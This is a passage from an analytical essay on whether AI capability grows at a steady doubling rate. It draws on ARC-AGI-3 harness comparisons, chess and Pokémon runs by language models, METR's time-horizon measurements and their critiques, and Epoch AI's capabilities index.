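Three or four scores from different models, made by two companies, can't establish a law. No theory implies that log-odds should rise in a straight line here, either. The odds in this table come from a squared ratio of action counts, so they can't be used to predict the results of games as Elo odds can, or any other particular outcome.

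ARC Prize found that once leading models can solve a game, they usually need about as many actions as a human, though it had expected them to need many more. This would help explain the leap in July, because a model's score on a game rises from almost nothing to nearly full marks once it can solve it.

Some of the rise may also come from practice on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used the right color for each number in the puzzles, although nobody had told it which color each number stood for. The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3's private games to differ from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful but doesn't rule it out.

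### Same model, different harness

Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarizes the conversation when it gets too long.

OpenAI had tried similar changes on its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol in July, after it scored only 7.8% on the official test. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced only a sixth as much output.

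The new harness raised Astra's best score by 6.4 in log-odds, more than the 5.8 that the record had gained since March under the official conditions. The exact figure means little, because small differences in scores near 100% become large differences in log-odds. At max effort, for example, Astra scored 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, a gain of 3.7. Sol gained 1.4 from OpenAI's changes.

The benefit of a new harness seems to depend on the model, although the two comparisons used different sets of games and slightly different software. This would make a new harness harder to correct for than the SSDF's switch to a new computer in 2008.

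Comparing scores from different harnesses can greatly exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the widely shared scores of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol came from different harnesses, and that TNW itself had published them without that caveat. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. TNW also reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none.

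ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same conditions, and because it thinks a truly general system should manage with them. OpenAI replies that these conditions remove features its models rely on in ordinary use. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, told The Decoder that separate settings for each company create "a potential parity issue", but he accepts them if the settings and costs are clear. The Provider Adapter is a better guide to what customers can do with Astra, but measuring a rate of progress requires conditions that stay fixed.

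Outside developers have gone further with harnesses. One from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. Strands Agents, which makes harnesses, claims 99.95% for Opus 5, which officially scored 30.16%. The result is the vendor's own and presumably comes from the public games. If it holds up, much of the ability that appeared in September already existed in July. Scores on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which uses the public games, range from 5.2% for a general-purpose harness to 95.3% for one to which the foundation added as much human knowledge as it could.

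A harness can let a general model build something like an engine. When a harness allowed Astra to run its own code, Astra wrote a route finder for a maze game, then a program for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols.

Test conditions vary even more in later results. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) reports a score of 16.53 in the foundation's contest on hidden games, where entries must run offline on a single GPU within nine hours. This contest and the test on which Astra scored 62.7% allow very different amounts of compute, so a chart that placed the two scores in sequence would show a misleading sharp drop.

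### Chess without an engine

In August 2025 Google's competition platform Kaggle opened Game Arena, where general-purpose models play games against each other. Its first event was a chess knockout for eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Opus and Grok 4. OpenAI's o3 won. The announcement, quoted in Chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, said the models were playing "not very well atm!"

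Chessdom reports that each pair of models played at least 40 matches for the ranking, with no chess tools and no software to check their moves. The resulting "Elo-like" ratings compare the models with other language models, so if all eight improved equally, the gaps between their ratings would not change.

Illegal moves also affect such ratings. Suppose a model would win every game, except that 1% of its moves are illegal and any illegal move forfeits the game. It would avoid illegal moves throughout a 40-move game 67% of the time (0.99^40), and a 67% score corresponds to a lead of 122 rating points over its opponents. If its illegal-move rate fell to 0.1%, it would score 96%, which corresponds to a lead of 556 points. Its rating would rise by more than 430 points even though its legal moves were no better.

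*LLM CHESS* (2025) tries to separate these abilities. Over 50 models first play 30 games each as Black against an opponent that picks legal moves at random. This shows which models can finish a game without breaking the instructions and which play well enough to face a chess engine. Thirty games are too few to rank the models precisely, and the study doesn't use them for that.

The better models then play an engine with adjustable strength. Its lowest level has an estimated rating of about 250, based on games on Chess.com, and each further level adds 125. A model that matched the tenth level would be rated about 1375. Stockfish 17.1 was rated 3792 on CCRL's blitz list of May 2026, some 2,400 points higher. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but that can't explain such a large gap.

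Game Arena has since added poker and the social deduction game Werewolf. On 22 January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Werewolf table, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. That table uses another measure, an "equilibrium rating", so its results can't be combined with the chess results to make a longer series.

### Finishing Pokémon

Pokémon Red and Blue are children's adventure games in which the player explores a world, trains creatures and wins eight badges before the final battles. An Anthropic researcher began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt at Red in February 2025. Tom's Guide's *Pokémon reveals what AI still gets wrong* describes Claude getting stuck for hours at a time and never finishing. By April, Claude's best run had earned three badges, according to TechRadar, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had all eight in Blue. Gemini finished Blue in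 May.

The harnesses differed, so those results don't show how much better Gemini was. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* reports early tests of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models in the same software. The differences were fairly subtle, and without a refined harness all the models struggled to leave the first room. *Research Notes*, which covers similar runs, calls the models' reading of the screen "Bad. Really Bad." Its author considered adding a second copy of Claude just to give directions, partly to avoid spending about $1,500 on 50,000 steps through one cave.

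Later runs were faster, but people reported them in different units. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 406 hours to finish Pokémon Blue, while GPT-5's run is usually reported as 6,470 steps. In a later game, Pokémon Crystal, GPT-5.1 needed 108 hours and Gemini 3 Pro about 424. Hours depend on how quickly a company's servers respond, and one step can cover many button presses in one harness but only one in another.

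The clearest progress is that models need less help to play. Earlier models could barely find their way out of the bedroom where the game starts. By July 2026, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, using only images of the screen. But finishing a game is a yes-or-no result, so it can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

### Which record could show a doubling time?

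Game results from general-purpose AI models can't yet support a doubling-trend forecast. ARC-AGI-3 has the most consistent record, but it covers only six months, and Astra has already reached the benchmark's ceiling with the Provider Adapter. The Pokémon runs have no common measure.

Epoch AI has changed how it runs its card-game benchmark, in which models can complete up to 21 objectives. It used to test each model with two memory settings and keep the better result. It now uses one setting for all models except Anthropic's Claude Fable models, which benefit from a larger one. In September 2026, it also banned a card. The changes are sensible, but a trend line through old and new scores would include their effects.

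The engine ladder in *LLM CHESS* is the most promising design for measuring a trend. Its opponents don't improve and cover a wide range of strength, so a model's odds against a fixed level could double many times before reaching a limit. Testers would have to repeat the test every few months with the same prompt and rules, and report illegal moves separately from lost games. Whenever they changed the harness, they would also have to rerun some old models, as engine testers replay old programs on new computers.

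## Whether AI capability in general doubles at a steady rate

The strongest evidence that AI in general improves by steady doubling comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR tests models on software tasks graded by how long a skilled human needs to do them, much as *LLM CHESS* tests them against a ladder of chess engines. The best models have moved up METR's scale so regularly since 2019 that The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart with Moore's law.

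### From timed tasks to a time horizon

Thomas Kwa and his colleagues at METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The model usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person.

METR uses 228 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours. A program scores every answer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR typically times about four engineers on each task. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two.) For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times, so it used an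 expert's estimate.

Each model then attempts the same tasks, currently six times each according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

ln(odds of success) = α − β × log₂(task length).

The constant α is larger for more capable models, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At 50% success the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon h satisfies

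log₂ h = α / β.

METR (2026) puts the horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. Suppose, for simplicity, that each doubling of task length halves GPT-5's odds of success, which makes β about 0.69 and α about 5.4. GPT-5 then has odds of 2 to 1 on a 107-minute task, a success rate of 67%. Its odds are 4 to 1 on a 54-minute task, or 80%, and it succeeds 33% of the time on a 428-minute task. The real results are less uniform across tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

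This is close to the Elo formula, with tasks in place of opponents. With the slope in the example, doubling a model's horizon doubles its odds of success on every task, just as gaining 120 rating points doubles a chess player's odds against every opponent. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals is therefore like a rating that rises at a constant rate.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR doesn't use the dates when it calculates the horizons, so the method doesn't force the points onto a line.

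### Seven months, or three

From 2019 to 2025, METR's trend line has a doubling time of 196 days, or about seven months. Shorter periods give faster rates. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. The table extends each rate for two years from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), whose time horizon METR put at 320 minutes.

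| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Projected horizon, late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 13-fold | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold | 255 hours |
| Later reading | 4 months | 64-fold | 340 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 300-fold | 1,600 hours |

The projections range from less than two weeks of work to forty weeks, at forty hours per week. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, and that range alone allows for 23-fold to 113-fold growth in two years. METR gives no interval for the 89-day figure, which is based on even fewer models.

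Kwa and his colleagues predicted in 2025 that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a horizon of about one hour. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would require 7.4 doublings, which would take four years at the long-run rate but less than two at the rate since 2024.

The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. On the new set, the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. METR also tested fewer models on the new tasks, so the two estimates don't use quite the same data. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent horizons by a smaller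 amount.

### Where the tasks run out

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those.

The problem was already serious with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or eleven months of progress at the fastest rate in the table and almost two years at the slowest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." For Anthropic's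 next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR extended the trend at its long-run rate, which implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours at the end of the year. She set her median forecast higher, at 24 hours, in case progress had sped up, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. By early March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. This is a counterexample to the dated trend forecasts for chess and Go champions, which had all been too early, though the width of the interval makes it hard to tell how far off she was.

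METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) includes results on much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

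### The same progress as a straight line

Epoch AI measures general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A statistical model estimates each AI system's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, and uses the gap between them to predict the system's score. Nguyen and Fithian note that the index can cover many kinds of test, but its points are harder to interpret than hours of human work.

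The best score on the index rises by roughly 14 to 15 points a year. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 had 150 points in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra had 167 in September 2026. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb that connects this scale to METR's. Among the models METR tested, about five index points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. That makes

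80% horizon = constant × 2^(index/5).

By this rule, a rise of 14 to 15 points a year is 2.8 to 3 doublings of the horizon, or one about every four months. Between GPT-5 and Astra, the index rose by 11%, while the horizon implied by the rule grew more than tenfold. The 11% is meaningless because the index, like Elo ratings, has no natural zero.

The rule of thumb comes from models on METR's own chart, so its match with the four-month doubling time is not independent confirmation. But the index draws on far more tests, which makes it useful for choosing the period over which to measure the trend. Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. At five points per doubling, the doubling time fell from about seven and a half months to four. Both records suggest that progress sped up around 2024, so a single line through all the data since 2019 averages a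 slower period with a faster one.

### Is the rate itself rising?

If AI models speed up the research that produces better models, the doubling time should keep getting shorter. METR looked for this effect inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's version of the Epoch index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A constant slope on such an index means regular doubling, so a slope 1.9 times as steep means the doubling time has almost halved.

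METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI in research, though METR considered this number very uncertain. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

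Naam is more skeptical. He argues that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its competitors, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Public results for frontier models fit his view better. From GPT-5 to Astra, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose about 16 points a year, hardly faster than the trend since 2024. But METR's figure includes models that Anthropic had not released, and any acceleration among those would appear in public results only later.

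### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the same data support the opposite conclusion. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂).

Here σ is the standard S-shaped function, which rises from 0 to 1, and γ is the height at which the curve levels off. The fitted inflection point, where growth begins to slow, is 6 June 2025. If that is right, the fastest growth was already over when the paper was published. The sigmoid also fitted the horizons much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340.

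That comparison favors the sigmoid because of how Ge and colleagues measured the errors. They minimized squared errors in the horizon itself, so a 10% miss on a horizon of 173 minutes counts about 30,000 times as much as a 10% miss on one minute. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues' fit therefore depends on a handful of models from late 2024 to late 2025, and hardly at all on the first five years of data, when horizons grew from seconds to minutes. Over such a short period, a noisy exponential can easily look like a straight line. A sigmoid is nearly straight around its inflection point, so the fit puts the inflection in the middle of those models.

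Logarithms also suit the measurement errors. METR's interval for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes around an estimate of 214, roughly a factor of two in either direction. For short horizons, the uncertainty in minutes is far smaller. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing curves fitted in different ways is unfair, and that a sigmoid has an extra parameter to adjust.

They don't state a plateau, but it can be estimated because a sigmoid reaches half its final height at its inflection point. Of the 15 models they fitted, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4 were released closest to the inflection date. METR's original estimates for these two were 94 and 109 minutes, so the plateau should be around 200 minutes. A sigmoid with the same inflection date that levels off at 210 minutes passes within three minutes of METR's original estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On this curve,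 the best models would never get much beyond three and a half hours.

| Model | Date METR added it | 50% horizon | METR's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.9 hours | 1.4–6.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8–21 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

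The first two rows use the same set of tasks as the fit. Opus 4.5 was already above the plateau, but its interval is very wide, so it is weak evidence. Opus 4.6 is much stronger evidence because the bottom of its interval is above the 3.5-hour plateau. However, METR tested it on the newer tasks, which had raised some recent horizons by as much as 55%. Raising the plateau by 55% would bring it to about 5.4 hours, the bottom of the Opus 4.6 interval. Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, is well above even the raised plateau. METR published the Opus 4.6 estimate eleven days after the date on the preprint by Ge and colleagues.

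Their second model, which is harder to dismiss, treats capability as the product of two technologies, each with its own sigmoid. One is the base model, which learns from large amounts of text. The other is reasoning, which is extra training to work through a problem step by step before answering. It reached the public with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. In their fit, the base model's sigmoid passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning sigmoid would do so in June 2026.

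Several sigmoids multiplied together can look exponential for a long time. A sigmoid grows exponentially while it is far below its inflection point, and when sigmoids are multiplied, their growth rates add. Each time one levels off, the product's growth rate falls by that curve's share. With two equal components, the doubling time would double when the first levels off, and growth would stop when the second does. Ge and colleagues argue that progress will plateau without new breakthroughs of the same size.

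Doubling times have instead become shorter since 2024. Their model can allow for this, because a component that arrives late and improves quickly speeds up the total for a while. But their projection stayed close to METR's long-run exponential trend until July 2026, when Cotra estimates the trend would have reached about ten hours. Mythos Preview had passed 16 hours by May, so both the trend and their projection were too low. Neither Epoch AI's index in September nor METR's update in November shows the plateau they projected would follow.

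None of this rules out a later plateau. METR argues against sigmoids because, when they are fitted to data from the early part of the curve, small differences in the measurements lead to very different plateaus, but the same problem keeps METR from excluding a plateau. Ge and colleagues present their work as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast. The most useful part of their argument is the advice to look at the components separately. Moore did this for chips in 1975, and predicted a slower doubling rather than a halt because only one of the three sources of growth was nearly used up. Nobody outside the AI companies has enough information to do the same for the leading models.

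### Ten times longer is not always the same step

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption with METR's results for 26 AI models. They replaced log₂(task length) in the formula with a flexible function of it and estimated that function's shape from the data.

The function was close to a straight line for most task lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes a few minutes. A model that moves from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than a model that moves from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold step. Their version predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than the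 standard curve did, on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

They say they do not challenge the exponential growth itself, but the flat stretch makes the fastest doubling times harder to interpret. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and GPT-4o had one of 5 or 6 minutes. Trend lines that start in 2023 or 2024 therefore begin inside the flat stretch, where a small improvement in ability gives a large increase in the horizon, and this could make the recent rate look too fast.

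It can't explain all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already at 60 minutes in February 2025, above the flat stretch, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 113 days. Two models are very little evidence, but the pace beyond 30 minutes was clearly faster than one doubling every seven months.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each AI model without converting anything into hours. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), a closer match than their own corrected horizons. METR's straight line may therefore be a better record of ability than of how long a task models can handle. That would make it useful for judging whether progress is steady, but not for predicting when AI will be able to do a month's work. Tasks longer than 30 hours could include another flat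 stretch or a steep one, and nobody can tell which from the shorter tasks.

Running a model on the same task repeatedly adds less information than the number of runs suggests. If the results of those runs were independent, as the standard curve assumes, about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. A model mostly either can do a task or can't, so extra precision has to come from more tasks.

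### Other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method beyond software, to areas such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. The data were weaker than for software. In video understanding, the time a task takes humans predicted AI success so poorly that METR doubted whether a time horizon made sense. Nguyen and Fithian cite later work by Mertens and colleagues that found a similarly weak relationship across a broad range of jobs. When human time doesn't predict difficulty, a very small improvement in a model's abilities can greatly lengthen its horizon.

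Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace workers. He relies partly on METR's own list of differences: in its tasks, a program scores every answer, no other people or AI systems are involved, resources are seldom limited, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours. It also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

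These objections concern the level of the trend line more than its slope. If real work is always ten times harder than the benchmark, each milestone comes about 13 months later, assuming a four-month doubling time, but the growth rate stays the same. The objections become serious if the gap grows, and Naam argues it does. He estimates that AI models achieve 80% success on real research tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies.

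OpenAI's own report, *Research acceleration* (2026), seems to describe much faster progress, but both accounts can be right. It gives the rates at which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, succeed at real research work. The table's first two rows are OpenAI's figures, and the last two come from drawing METR's type of curve through them.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
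| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, not far from the pace on METR's tasks. At the rate in the last row, the 80% horizon would take about a year and a half to double. The two rates differ because agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve. These figures are rough because two points determine each curve and the 80% horizons lie far below the shortest tasks in the data. The close match with Naam's 16 minutes may be luck. On METR's own tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

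An agent's success depends as much on the kind of work as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The average success rate can rise because researchers hand over more of the easy work, even if the agents get no better at any kind of task.

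### Which lessons from games carry over

In chess and Go, ratings rose steadily while compute rose steadily, so forecasting strength partly meant forecasting spending. METR's trend line has the same weakness. It relates horizons only to dates, so extending it assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep growing at the same rate, including training compute, which has grown roughly fivefold a year. According to Infobae, METR saw no major obstacle in compute, data or algorithms to further progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months. But METR had changed its view of the obstacles several times during the assessment and had no confidence in that conclusion.

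The choice of scale also matters for general AI, and it is harder to make than in chess, where everyone can agree on what a win is. General AI is measured on a list of tasks that somebody has written, and when METR revised its list, its estimate of the doubling time changed by a fifth even though the models were the same.

Engines also play by rules that never change, so testers can run programs written decades apart against each other. METR could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, it kept the old estimates and joined them to the new ones, much as Thompson and colleagues joined ratings from games against humans to ratings from games against engines.

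Having a clear winner makes games useful for training AI as well as testing it. AlphaGo Zero could improve by playing itself because the rules determined who had won. Similarly, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America notes that this method is much harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new direction for research. Game records and METR's original tasks both come from areas where success is easy to check and progress has been fastest, so they are weak evidence about progress on tasks where success is harder to judge.

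Measurement also gets more expensive as models improve, which did not happen with games. Two engines can play thousands of games overnight, however strong they are. To time four engineers on a 16-hour task, METR has to pay for 64 hours of skilled work, and a task that takes a working month would need nearly 670 hours. If horizons double every four months, the cost of timing people on tasks long enough to measure the next model doubles at the same rate.
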